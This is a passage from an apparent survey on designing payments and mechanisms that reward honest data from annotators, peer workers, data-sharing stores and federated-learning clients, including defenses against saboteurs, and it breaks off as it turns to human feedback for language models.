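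The total for the batch is still about 80, and no rule based on accuracy can reduce it. Effort on a label barely changes the chance that it is right, so the annotator must expect to earn 80 more for a correct label than for an incorrect one. As p falls, the batches have to get larger to keep the pay per label down. The learner also has to know the correct label for every item in the batch, so it has little need for the annotator.

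### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the learner deliberately make the assistant's label wrong on a random fraction ρ of tasks and pay the annotator a bonus b for correcting it. The annotator can't tell which tasks these are, so each extra unit of effort on any task earns ρb on average, and the annotator's optimal effort is ρb, which doesn't depend on p. If a tenth of the tasks have planted errors and the bonus is 8, effort is 0.8 and the average bonus is 0.64 per label.

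The learner has to know the right answers only for the planted tasks, but it learns nothing new from them. If it plants too many, it wastes money on known answers, and if it plants too few, it must pay very large bonuses to keep annotators working as hard. If annotators also get a base fee of 1 per label and the bonus is 8, the best share of planted tasks is about 11 per cent by the formula of Yin and colleagues.

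Annotators still miss some of the assistant's errors, but the learner can correct for this. Suppose they catch 80 per cent of errors, and their corrections raise the share of positive labels by 0.8 percentage points. The learner divides that increase by the catch rate, 0.8, and concludes that the assistant's share of positive labels was 1 point too low. The learner can use the share of planted tasks that annotators correct to estimate the share of natural errors they catch.

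The whole method, which also chooses the most informative items to label, needed about 80 per cent less money than the alternatives to produce equally precise estimates in tests on survey data, and about 70 per cent less on protein data. It also did better when annotators made only 25 to 75 per cent of the effort that the learner had predicted. But the annotators were simulated and chose their effort by a formula, so the tests can't show how real people would respond to planted errors.

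### Can annotators spot them?

If annotators can recognise planted tasks before checking anything, they will work only on those, and the method fails. This risk depends on where the errors come from. The learner can alter the assistant's labels, which is easy on a large scale, but unnatural mistakes may make the planted tasks recognisable. The learner can also reuse the assistant's past mistakes that annotators corrected. These look natural because they are real, but there may not be enough of them.

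Yin and colleagues argue that an annotator usually has to check a label to find out that it is wrong, and checking is what the learner wants to pay for. If a tenth of tasks are planted and p is 1 per cent, an annotator who finds an error can be about 92 per cent sure that it was planted, but has already done the checking by then. Planted errors can be easier to fix than natural ones, as long as they are equally hard to find. In proofreading, for example, most of the effort goes into reading carefully.

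Numerical labels are harder to alter convincingly, because a careful annotator may reasonably accept a change that is too small, and anyone can spot one that is too large.

Annotators who can partly recognize planted tasks have less incentive to make an effort, but they still have some. Their effort depends on how likely they think it is that an ordinary task is planted. If that probability is 8 per cent instead of 10, effort falls from 0.8 to 0.64. In the simulations, the method still did better than the alternatives in this case.

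A more serious problem is that annotators may use an outside AI model. The method relies on the learner controlling the labels that annotators copy, but many workers on Prolific have used ChatGPT to answer studies. An annotator who submits an outside model's answer to each task will correct most altered labels and collect the bonuses without checking anything. Reusing an older assistant's mistakes fails in the same way if the outside model is better than the older assistant.

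For this situation, Yin and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that the annotator's AI assistant is known to get wrong. They warn that this may make the sample less representative of the data the learner cares about. Such tasks also become harder to find as assistants improve, so the learner again has to pay more for effort when AI errors are rare.

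## Can honesty be rewarded when nobody can check the data?

Planting errors works only if the learner knows some of the right answers. A learner who knows none of them can still compare providers' reports with one another, as Cai and colleagues do when they pay for effort. Researchers call this approach peer prediction.

### Paying for agreement

Suppose two workers answer yes-or-no questions about images. The right answer is yes for half of the images, and each worker who makes an effort is right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Two honest workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). If the learner pays each worker 1 whenever they agree, each honest worker earns an average of 0.68 per question. But each could earn 1 per question if both always answered yes without looking at the images.

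Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solve this problem by subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway. In the simplest version, two workers label one shared image, and each also labels an image the other does not see. A worker earns 1 if their labels for the shared image match and loses 1 if their labels for the unshared images match.

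| What the two workers do | Agreement on the shared image | Agreement on unshared images | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One is honest, the other always answers yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both always answer yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other reverses every answer | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Both reverse every answer | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both paste in the same chatbot's answers | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

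The learner can scale these amounts to cover the cost of effort. If checking an image costs a worker 5 cents, for example, a unit of pay must be worth at least 28 cents. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest effort is then a Nash equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more.

Honest workers earn less when nearly all the right answers are the same. If a share h of the right answers are yes and workers are right with probability p, honest workers earn 2(2p − 1)²h(1 − h) on average. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out the factor of 2.) If p is 0.8 and 99 per cent of the right answers are yes, they earn only 0.007, and the learner has to multiply the payments by about 25 to provide the same incentive as when the right answers are evenly split between yes and no.

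Two workers who both reverse every answer earn as much as honest ones. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, point out that a learner cannot detect the reversal without further information, such as whether yes or no is more often right. Even that information would not help in the balanced example, but a few images with known labels would, because honest workers get about 80 per cent of them right and reversing workers about 20 per cent. The problem is probably not serious in practice, because the workers would have to do all the work and then coordinate on reversing their answers for no extra pay.

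Dasgupta and Ghosh also consider a small chance that a worker's peer is trustworthy, even if the learner can't tell which peers are. They conclude that honest effort is then essentially the only equilibrium. A trustworthy peer makes effort worth something even when everyone else is lazy, but it does not rule out workers reversing their answers. If one peer in ten is honest and the others reverse, a worker still earns 0.144 by reversing and loses 0.144 by being honest.

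The chatbot in the last row is a more realistic threat. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that workers cannot collude because they do not know who their peers are, but workers can all copy the same chatbot without coordinating. If the chatbot answers yes half the time, workers who copy it earn nearly three times as much as honest workers, however inaccurate it is.

### Paying for information

Subtracting chance agreement also rewards people for reporting unpopular answers honestly. Suppose 90 per cent of restaurant ratings are good. A diner who has just had a bad meal thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the next diner at the same restaurant will have one too. If diners are paid simply for agreeing, a rating of "bad" earns 0.3 on average and "good" earns 0.7, so the diner earns more by lying. With chance agreement subtracted, "bad" earns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and "good" earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

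Kong (2016) generalises the idea in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*. The learner pays each worker according to the mutual information between their reports and a peer's, which measures how much knowing one set of reports reduces uncertainty about the other. In the image example, the mutual information between two honest workers' reports is 0.096 bits per image. It falls to 0.053 bits if one of them replaces a quarter of the answers with coin tosses, and to zero if one always answers yes.

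No way of garbling the answers can raise it. Let S be what a worker saw, R what the worker reported, and P the peer's report. The worker bases R on S alone, so someone who knows S learns nothing more about P from R. The information that S and R together give about P is therefore just I(S; P). If we learn R first and S second, the same total splits into two parts:

I(S; P) = I(R; P) + I(S; P | R).

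The last term is the information S adds about P once we know R. It cannot be negative, so I(R; P) is at most I(S; P), the amount the worker gets by being honest.

A consistent relabelling, such as reversing every answer, leaves mutual information unchanged. In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) prove that reports are as useful as possible for every decision only if each worker reports honestly or relabels one-to-one. The learner can use relabelled reports if it finds out what the labels mean, but it can't recover information that a worker's reports leave out.

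Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, study what a learner must know for any such payment to work. Suppose a diner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the next diner will have a good meal. This belief suggests that the diner's own meal was good if 30 per cent of meals in the town are good, but bad if 70 per cent are. If the learner doesn't know which rate applies and asks about only one restaurant, no payment rule makes honesty best in both cases. With several restaurants, the learner can estimate the usual rate from the other reports and set payments so that a diner expects to earn more by answering "good" only if they think the next diner is more likely than usual to give a good rating. For payments that treat each task separately, Zheng and colleagues prove that honesty can be made strictly best only if boundaries like this usual rate separate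 the beliefs behind different answers.

With three or more labels, the learner also needs to know which labels tend to occur together. One extension of Dasgupta and Ghosh's method pays for any pair of labels that occurs more often than chance would predict. If annotators often confuse sidewinders with horned vipers, then when one annotator sees either snake, a peer is more likely than usual to report either label. The two labels then earn the same payment, so annotators have no reason to tell the snakes apart.

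The original 2005 version of peer prediction required the learner to know how workers' observations are related. Han and colleagues' method learns this relationship over many rounds while keeping honesty the best choice with high probability. For a fixed number of workers, the extra cost over T rounds is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average extra cost per round goes to zero.

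### What people do

The largest experiment described here had discouraging results. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) recruited over 3,000 people on Mechanical Turk. In each round, players in groups of three or four privately received one of two kinds of sweet from a house whose type they did not know. They then reported which kind they had, and their pay depended on one another's reports. Under one of the paper's payment rules, players earn an average of 0.91 if all are honest, but 1.20 or 1.50 if all report the same kind of sweet every time.

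When such empty agreement paid more than honesty, most players settled on it. That result has little bearing on Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which pays nothing for constant answers. More worryingly, when Gao and colleagues changed the payments so that naming the same sweet no longer paid, players stopped doing it but did not become honest. Without peer prediction, most players were honest throughout.

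*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that reporting a sweet honestly took little effort in the experiment, and that nobody told the players honesty was an equilibrium. The instructions also said that false claims were acceptable. Peer prediction may help more where honest answers require work, and Gao and colleagues limit their warning to cases where honesty takes about as much effort as strategic behaviour.

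Other evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when they were rewarded for honesty using the Bayesian truth serum, a related method that also asks people to predict how others will answer. But according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a 2020 trial of peer prediction for long-term forecasts was unconvincing because every group's average error was larger than random guessing would have produced.

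### Sharing whole data sets

Organisations that pool data can reward one another with data instead of money. Suppose 25 stores want to estimate how much the average customer would pay for a new coat. Customers' answers have a standard deviation of 10, and each customer costs 0.01 to survey. Each store wants to minimise the squared error of its estimate plus its own survey costs.

A store working alone would survey 100 customers. If the stores pool their data, the best plan is for each to survey 20. But every customer costs the same to survey, so free-riding keeps the stores' combined total at 100, as it did for the managers with linear costs. Requiring each store to submit 20 answers doesn't solve the problem, because a store can make up its answers, receive everyone else's data and leave the made-up answers out of its own analysis.

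In *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023) propose a server that checks each store's submission against the others and returns worse data to stores whose submissions look different.

1. A store submits its data. If it follows the server's recommendation, these are honest answers from 20 customers.
2. The server picks 20 answers at random from the other stores' data and gives them to the store unaltered.
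3. It calculates the gap between the average of those answers and the average of the store's own submission.
4. It adds random noise to the other 460 answers before passing them on. The variance of the noise is about 28 times the square of the gap.
5. The store combines all the data, giving less weight to the noisy answers.

Surveying more customers brings a store's average closer to the others, which reduces the noise. The server sets the multiplier, here 28, so that a store does best by surveying exactly 20 customers. A store that invents 20 answers whose average is 10 away from the truth has a squared error of about 2.7, which is worse than it would have had working alone.

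| Arrangement | Customers surveyed in total | Squared error | Cost per store | Loss per store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each store works alone | 2,500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Simple pooling, in equilibrium | 100 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Pooling with added noise | 500 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Simple pooling, if every store did its share | 500 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Honest stores also receive noisy data because two averages of 20 answers differ by chance, so the error is 0.54 rather than 0.20. The total loss in this example is 1.85 times the minimum. The ratio approaches 2 as the number of stores grows, and Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy prove that it never exceeds 2. A similar mechanism can bring the total loss as close to the minimum as the designer likes if stores have to use an estimate that the server calculates for them, as when a company installs a shared model on customers' devices.

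Honesty is one equilibrium, but there are others. If every store adds the same constant to its data and subtracts it from its final estimate, no store's loss changes. Similarly, two workers lose nothing if they both reverse their answers.

### Unequal costs and paying customers

The guarantee is much weaker when stores can collect different data. In *Data Sharing for Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*, Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2024) allow costs to differ by provider and by the quantity measured. Their mechanism keeps the total loss of m providers within a factor of order √m of the minimum, and they prove that no mechanism can guarantee a factor of smaller order in equilibrium.

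The hardest case is a provider who is the only source of some data, such as a hospital with patients that no other hospital sees. Nobody can check its submissions, so it collects only as much data as suits itself. If only one of the 25 stores could survey customers, it would survey just 100. Everyone's squared errors and costs would then add up to 26, compared with a minimum of 10 if it surveyed 500. With 10,000 stores, the total would be about 50 times the minimum.

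Two data sources are enough, in principle, to reward honesty. *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) designs a market in which a broker buys data from contributors and sells it to people who want to estimate a mean. The cheapest contributor collects all the data except one point. The second-cheapest collects that point, and the broker adjusts payments according to the gap between the two contributors' averages. If a data point costs the cheapest contributor 1 cent and the second-cheapest 5 cents, checking adds only 4 cents to the cost of collection. The paper proves that no mechanism can earn contributors more in equilibrium.

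But checking against one data point makes pay very risky. Suppose a contributor surveys 100 customers at a total cost of 1, and the broker deducts a multiple of the squared gap from a fixed fee. The multiple must be 1 for surveying 100 customers to be the contributor's best choice. The gap's variance is then 101, almost all of it from the single check, so the deduction has a standard deviation of about 143. That standard deviation would be 2.8 if the second contributor also surveyed 100 customers. The theory ignores this risk because it assumes that contributors care only about average pay.

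Whether honesty is a contributor's best choice in this market also depends on whether the others are honest. If everyone else invents data from some normal distribution, a contributor does best by inventing matching data at no cost, so no useful mechanism in this setting can make honesty the best choice regardless of what the others do.

### Comparing whole distributions

Comparing providers' averages can encourage them to invent data when the data are not normally distributed. Suppose the true share of yes answers in a population is unknown, but shares near one half are more likely than extreme ones. A provider who asks four people and gets four yeses has an average of 100 per cent, which is probably too high. Adding two invented yeses and two invented noes lowers the average to 75 per cent. Under one common assumption about which shares are likely, this is exactly the best estimate of the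 true share, so the fake data bring the provider closer to the others on average.

In *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025) remove this advantage by having the learner make the adjustment. The learner picks one value at random from the other providers' data and finds what share of their remaining data lies at or below it. It then uses the provider's submission to predict that share as accurately as possible, and charges the provider the squared error. Altering the data can only make the prediction worse, and submitting more genuine data improves it. For images and text, the learner first converts each item into numbers and repeats the comparison for each number.

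The best prediction requires the learner to know in advance how likely different distributions are. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues also offer a version that doesn't need this knowledge. It compares the share of each data set that is at or below the chosen value. They prove that lying can reduce the average charge by at most a small amount, which goes to zero as the data grow. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an honest provider's average charge is never larger than that amount and charges cannot be negative, so no lie could reduce it by more.

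The case for the simpler version therefore rests on experiments. In one, a provider with 500 genuine questions about articles added 500 fake sentences from a small language model, and its average charge rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. In another, adding fake pictures of flowers also raised the charge. However, simply comparing averages also caught the fakes in both experiments. The new approach had a clear advantage only in a simulation with yes-or-no data, where the learner knew how likely different shares of yes answers were.

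### Rivals who want one another to fail

Firms that train a model together may also compete for customers, so each gains if the others' models are bad. In *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023), each firm sends a server an average of its data, and the server returns the mean of these averages. Each firm's payoff is its rivals' average squared error minus a multiple of its own squared error.

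A firm can add noise to its message and then remove the effect of that noise from the shared estimate. This makes its rivals' estimates worse without hurting its own, so it gains by adding as much noise as possible, however much it values its own accuracy. If every firm does this, the shared estimate becomes useless.

The server can use a small charge to deter firms from adding noise to their messages. If one of N firms adds noise of variance v, each rival's squared error rises by v/N², and the firm gains the same amount. The noise also adds v to the expected squared gap between the firm's message and the other firms' average, so charging slightly more than 1/N² per unit of squared gap makes adding noise unprofitable. With 25 firms, 1/N² is 0.0016. In the mechanisms of Dorner and colleagues, payments cancel out on average if everyone is honest. For estimating a mean, they also propose an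 alternative without money, in which the server returns noisier estimates to firms that appear to be cheating.

Robust methods would leave an error that depends on the share of bad firms and does not shrink as more firms join. Payments that deter dishonesty avoid that error, but only if firms respond to them, and a saboteur may not. Dorner and colleagues found in tests that payments could also make honesty worthwhile when firms trained models on handwriting and Twitter data.

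### Paying for contributions, and for copies

Another way to divide money among providers is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. A provider's Shapley value is the increase in the model's value when that provider joins, averaged over all possible orders in which the providers could join.

Paying each provider the average value its data adds, across all the orders in which providers could join, rewards useful data but also rewards copying. Suppose two providers have interchangeable data sets. Whichever joins first adds 12 to the model's value, and the second adds nothing. Each is equally likely to be first, so each gets 6. If one provider submits its data again under another name, the 12 is split equally among three names. The copier then gets 8 and the other provider gets 4, although the model is no better. With nine names, the copier would get 10.8.

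A learner could discourage copying by paying less for data that closely resembles other data in the pool. But this penalises honest providers who have similar data, and it conflicts with peer prediction, which treats similarity as evidence of honesty. In the simplest version of comparing distributions, a provider gains nothing by repeating every entry, because the share of entries below any value stays the same. A provider who can see someone else's data could still submit that data instead of collecting any, and would look honest.

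### Honest providers who differ

A robust estimator discards a report that is far from the rest or limits its influence. The mechanisms in this section instead charge the provider according to how far the report is from the rest. Either approach can penalise an honest provider whose population differs from the others.

Suppose head office charges each of the five stores the squared gap between its report and the average of the other four. If everyone is honest, the store that needs 5 pays 6.25 and the store that needs 18 pays 189. The store that needs 18 can save money by reporting 4.25, the average of the others, whereas under the median it has little influence but no reason to lie.

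Dasgupta and Ghosh avoid this problem by assuming that each question has one right answer and that workers who make an effort are right more than half the time. Under these assumptions, someone who consistently disagrees with the others is wrong. They acknowledge that honest people may be in the minority when there is no right answer. Dorner and colleagues allow firms' true averages to differ, but they assume each average is a random draw from the same population, so no firm knows in advance that it will be unusual or expects to pay more than the others. This assumption doesn't fit a store that has always sold more than its neighbours and knows it.

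The learner can choose to compare each provider only with similar ones, such as large stores with other large stores. This requires at least two providers of each kind, and Clinton, Chen and colleagues show how much can go wrong when there is only one.

Paying for mutual information instead of agreement protects some dissenters. Suppose a car enthusiast and an animal lover rate search results for "Jaguar" and consistently disagree. If each judges their own kind of relevance correctly 80 per cent of the time, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule charges the enthusiast an average of 0.18 per result for rating honestly. Mutual information is as high when two people reliably disagree as when they reliably agree, so paying for it would give both raters as much as if they had agreed. But someone whose honest ratings are unrelated to anyone else's still earns nothing, just like a worker who answers at random.

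## Can one system handle selfish and hostile providers together?

A crowd of paid workers may include many who want the money and a few who want the project to fail. Paying workers for agreeing with one another and then putting their answers through a robust estimator can fail with such a crowd. The payments work only on people who respond to money, and saboteurs can distort them until selfish workers no longer have a reason to be honest. The estimator can then fail too, because it relies on everyone outside the contamination fraction being honest.

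Suppose workers label images under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which pays honest workers an average of 0.18 units per image. Checking an image takes 5 cents' worth of effort, so the learner pays 28 cents per unit, or just over 5 cents per image. Now suppose 10 per cent of the workers are saboteurs who check the images and reverse their answers. An honest worker loses an average of 0.18 units when paired with a saboteur, so average pay falls to 0.9 × 0.18 − 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.144 units, or about 4 cents. Selfish workers then do better by answering without looking, so an estimator designed for 10 per cent bad data receives only bad data.

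Doubling the pay would restore the incentive, but the learner would need a rough estimate of how many saboteurs there are. If they made up half the providers, no amount of pay would be enough.

Strategyproof rules such as the median avoid this problem, because under them a saboteur gives the other providers no reason to lie. But when the learner pays providers by comparing their reports, honesty is usually only an equilibrium, which means it is guaranteed to be a provider's best choice only if the others are honest too.

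### Incentives and outcomes that survive faulty players

Economists have studied a general version of this problem. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, calls a player faulty if they don't act on the preferences that others expect them to have. A faulty player may be confused or malicious, or may want something the game doesn't offer. Eliaz gives the example of Israeli Arabs who preferred Ehud Barak to Ariel Sharon but refused to vote because they wanted to punish Barak.

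A set of strategies is a k-fault tolerant Nash equilibrium if no player gains by departing from it, even when any k or fewer of the other players behave arbitrarily, as long as the rest follow the equilibrium. When k is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When k is one less than the number of players, each player's strategy is best whatever the others do. Kalai (2023) defines an index equal to the smallest k for which an equilibrium fails this test. It plays the same role for incentives as the breakdown point does for estimates.

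Sound incentives don't guarantee a good outcome. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is best whatever the others bid. But one faulty bidder who bids too much can take the item from the person who values it most. Sending every store the smallest report has the same weakness. Eliaz therefore also requires the outcome to be right when up to k players depart from the equilibrium. *Safe Implementation* (2023) notes that most research in this field ignores what happens after such departures.

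Eliaz proves that a planner can meet both requirements for a broad class of objectives if there are at least three players and k is less than n/2 − 1, where n is the number of players. With five players, that allows one faulty player. In the proof, each player announces everyone's preferences, an outcome and a number.

- If at least four players agree on an outcome that suits the preferences they announce, the planner chooses it.
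- If exactly three do, the other two can jointly replace it, but only with an outcome that they like no better according to the preferences the three announced. They want to do this only if the three have misstated their preferences.
- Otherwise, the player who named the largest number chooses.

This requires players to know one another's preferences, which anonymous workers don't.

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) also allows for collusion. In a (k, t)-robust equilibrium, no coalition of up to k players can deviate in a way that benefits any of its members, whatever up to t other players do. Eliaz's condition on incentives corresponds to k = 1. Abraham and colleagues call an equilibrium t-immune if up to t players cannot make anyone else worse off, whatever they do. Honest work in the image example is not even 1-immune, because each saboteur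 lowers honest workers' average pay.

One application is letting rival firms compute a statistic from their private databases without a trusted intermediary. According to *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, a set of slides on this research, a protocol that doesn't depend on knowing the players' payoffs needs more than 3k + 3t players to withstand k colluders and t players who behave arbitrarily. With two colluders and one arbitrary player, the protocol needs at least ten players. If payoffs are known and players can punish a cheat, eight are enough.

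Even then, an arbitrary player can supply false data. Abraham and colleagues accept any result computed from data with at most t false entries, and argue that a few false entries hardly affect a mean or a median. This is true of the mean only if the entries are bounded.

### The rowdy-crowds construction

*Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang, 2021) combines robust learning with peer prediction. In its model, every worker labels every image. A fraction α of the workers are saboteurs, who can pool what they see and submit any reports they like. The rest want only to maximise their expected pay, and each applies the same strategy to every image.

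A mechanism is ε-informed truthful if it meets three conditions, whatever the saboteurs do:

- If the other selfish workers are honest, none can gain more than ε by being dishonest.
- No other combination of strategies pays a selfish worker over ε more than honesty does, even if the saboteurs change their behaviour too.
- Honesty pays strictly more than any combination in which selfish workers' answers don't depend on the images.

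The last condition rules out a crowd that always answers yes. It also lets the learner compensate providers for their effort by scaling up the payments.

Schoenebeck and colleagues pay for a form of mutual information, which measures how far pairs of answers depart from chance:

½ Σ |P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)|.

Here P(x, y) is how often one worker answers x and the other answers y, and P(x) and P(y) are how often each gives those answers overall. In the image example, two honest workers both answer yes on 34 per cent of images, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Each of the four combinations of answers differs from chance by 9 percentage points, so the measure is 0.18.

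The simplest scheme compares each worker with one random peer. Schoenebeck and colleagues prove that, for a large crowd and many images, this scheme is ε-informed truthful with ε of about 4α. If 5 per cent of workers are saboteurs (α = 0.05), ε is about 0.2. That is more than the 0.18 that honest workers earn from one another, so the guarantee is useless.

Their better scheme estimates the pattern of agreement from the whole crowd.

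1. For each worker, the learner divides the images among the other workers, so that each peer has its own set of K images.
2. It records the worker's and the peer's answers on those images. Each peer therefore contributes a batch of K pairs of answers.
3. A robust learning algorithm combines the batches into one estimate of how often each pair of answers occurs.
4. The learner calculates the mutual information from this estimate and pays the worker that amount.

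Each saboteur controls only one batch, so the error in the payment is of order α/√K and shrinks as the batches grow. Schoenebeck and colleagues prove that if α is below a fixed limit, the scheme is ε-informed truthful for any ε above zero, given enough workers and images. The theorem assumes that every pair of workers is statistically alike and that selfish workers all use the same strategy. If they use different strategies, there could be an equilibrium in which some of them earn more than they would by being honest.

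When each image has a right answer, the same learning step can produce both the labels and the payments. The learner splits the workers into three groups and the images into two halves. It uses the first group's answers on one half to estimate how accurate workers are. It then uses that estimate to infer the right labels for the other half from the second group's answers. It pays the third group for the mutual information between their answers and the inferred labels. The groups rotate so that no worker influences the labels that determine their own pay. In the image example, honest workers earn 0.30 if the inferred labels are right, but 0.18 when the learner compares their answers with a peer's.

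### How many saboteurs is too many?

Schoenebeck and colleagues use Qiao and Valiant's algorithm for learning from batches, which limits α to 1/900. A crowd of 1,000 can therefore contain only one saboteur. In the version that infers labels, the limit is at most 1/2,700. Anyone who ignores the payments counts towards the limit, whether or not they mean harm. On Prolific, 21 of 408 workers supplied most of the AI-assisted submissions. If those 21 didn't respond to payments, their share of the crowd would be about 46 times the 1/900 limit.

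The theorem also requires a very large crowd. If α is half the limit and ε is 0.05, it requires about 10 million workers, each labelling about 10 million images, up to a constant factor.

These numbers come from the learning algorithm, and Schoenebeck and colleagues prove that a better one can replace it. Jain and Orlitsky had already designed a fast algorithm that tolerates any share of bad batches below one half, in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019). With 101 workers, 10,000 images and 10 per cent saboteurs, its error is about 0.02, again apart from a constant factor, which is small compared with an honest worker's 0.18. The version that infers labels has a further limit, which depends on workers' accuracy. By the paper's formula, it is about 13 per cent for workers who are right 80 per cent of the time.

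The theorem doesn't cover selfish workers who all copy the same chatbot, because it assumes their answers depend only on what they saw. It also puts no limit on what saboteurs earn, and Schoenebeck and colleagues leave detecting and punishing them to future work.

### A few judgements of the learner's own

A learner who can judge a few items directly can make use of a crowd's ratings even when most of the raters are unreliable. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers a crowd that rates many items, such as student essays, for a learner who wants to find the best fraction β of them. Only a fraction α of the raters are reliable, and the others may collude with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave. After the crowd has finished, the learner rates some randomly chosen items.

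If α is below one half, the learner can't avoid this work, because saboteurs could praise bad essays as consistently as reliable raters praise good ones. As in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, the learner uses its own judgements to choose among a few candidate answers, which here are large clusters of raters who agree with one another. If 20 per cent of raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate clusters of that size. Two raters seldom rate the same essay, so the algorithm first fills in the missing ratings by looking for a simple pattern in the whole table. It also caps how many essays each rater can place in the top group. Otherwise, a spammer who gave top marks to a random half of the essays would outweigh an honest rater who praised only a tenth.

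With 99 per cent probability, the chosen essays are on average at most ε worse than the best ones, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. The learner has to rate on the order of log(1/αβε)/(βε²) essays, and each rater on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴). Neither number grows with the size of the crowd. If α is 20 per cent, β is 50 per cent and ε is 0.1, then ignoring constant factors, the learner rates about 920 essays and each rater 2.5 million. Steinhardt and colleagues show that the learner's number is close to the minimum, but think the raters' number could probably be reduced.

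Their method includes no payments. A selfish rater who skips the reading counts as unreliable, so the learner needs another way to keep a fraction α of the crowd working.

A trusted participant can help a system handle selfish and hostile providers together. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that pay people to provide services such as servers or sensors. Earlier research on these networks assumed that only a limited share of participants were hostile and that the rest were honest. Milionis and colleagues instead assume that everyone is selfish.

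For example, a server's owner may lie about where it is. Observers estimate their distance from the server by how quickly it replies, so the owner can delay replies to make it seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. If the server is known to be inside a ring of observers, a mechanism can make honesty an equilibrium, because any false position inside the ring would require the server to seem closer to at least one observer than it really is.

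If there is any chance that one observer is unconditionally honest, perhaps because the network's owner runs it, honesty becomes the only equilibrium. But Milionis and colleagues also prove that, in general, no mechanism in this setting withstands collusion. Someone who secretly runs both the server and some of the observers can defeat the mechanism.

### Auditing hostile reports

*Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (Zhang, Parasnis and Amin, 2026) uses separate tools for selfish and hostile participants. In one example, a government sets research subsidies for firms that benefit from one another's research. The government polls one firm at a time about its costs and adjusts the subsidies after each answer.

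A selfish firm might misreport to raise its own subsidy. The government can charge the firm a payment that makes a nearly truthful report its best choice. Or it can send the firm several descriptions of its position in the network, only one of which is genuine. The firm then can't tell whether overstating or understating its costs would help it, because that depends on its real position, so it reports almost honestly if it fears the worst case.

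Neither tool works on a firm that wants to cause harm, so the government has other firms audit the report. Every firm's research spending under the initial subsidies is public. An auditor calculates what the polled firm would have spent if its report were true and compares that with what it actually spent. The calculation has to account for the effect of other firms' research, which the auditor estimates from its own costs. A single auditor's estimate is unreliable, so the government averages the estimates of B auditors and rejects the report if the mismatch is too large.

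With high probability, the error in an accepted report is at most proportional to 1/√B, so reducing this limit to a tenth takes 100 times as many auditors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs large batches for hostile misreports to do as little harm as the small errors that remain when firms are selfish.

The proof assumes that firms don't collude and that auditors follow the procedure. Each guarantee covers one type of behaviour, so the guarantees don't cover cases where some auditors are saboteurs or where selfish firms gain from a rival's rejection.

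### Proofs and simulations in federated learning

Federated learning can easily have both selfish and hostile clients, because the server can't see their data. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) combines a reward for clients with a quality threshold and a validation set held by the server. In simulations with 40 per cent malicious clients, the shared model reached 97.0 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 80.3 per cent on pictures of clothing. The method was more accurate than plain averaging and Krum on both. Under plain averaging, accuracy on digits fell from 95.3 to 43.5 per cent as the number of attackers rose.

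The filter stopped the attacks in the simulation, but it might not stop every attack, and real clients might not do honest work for the reward. The server also has the advantage of a validation set, which the rowdy-crowds learner doesn't have.

Stronger proofs exist for clients who are only selfish. Chen and Wang design payments for participants who train a model by exchanging updates with their neighbours. They prove that the model converges to the right answer and that the total a participant can gain by manipulating its gradients stays finite, however long training lasts. Without this limit, small gains in every round could add up to a strong incentive to manipulate.

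In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025) study clients who want an accurate model but would rather not pay to collect data. Without coordination, even the best equilibrium can cost arbitrarily more than cooperation. They propose calculating how much data each client should contribute and reimbursing its costs, and prove that this is strategyproof. But the proof covers only clients who want the model to work, and a saboteur could claim the same reimbursement for poisoned data.

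## What do the two frameworks say about human feedback for language models?

Companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to shape how their language models answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a three-part system. First, human labelers compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The company then fits a reward model, a function whose scores for responses predict the labelers' choices. Finally, it trains the language model to give high-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. The result is a policy, which determines how likely the model is to give each response.

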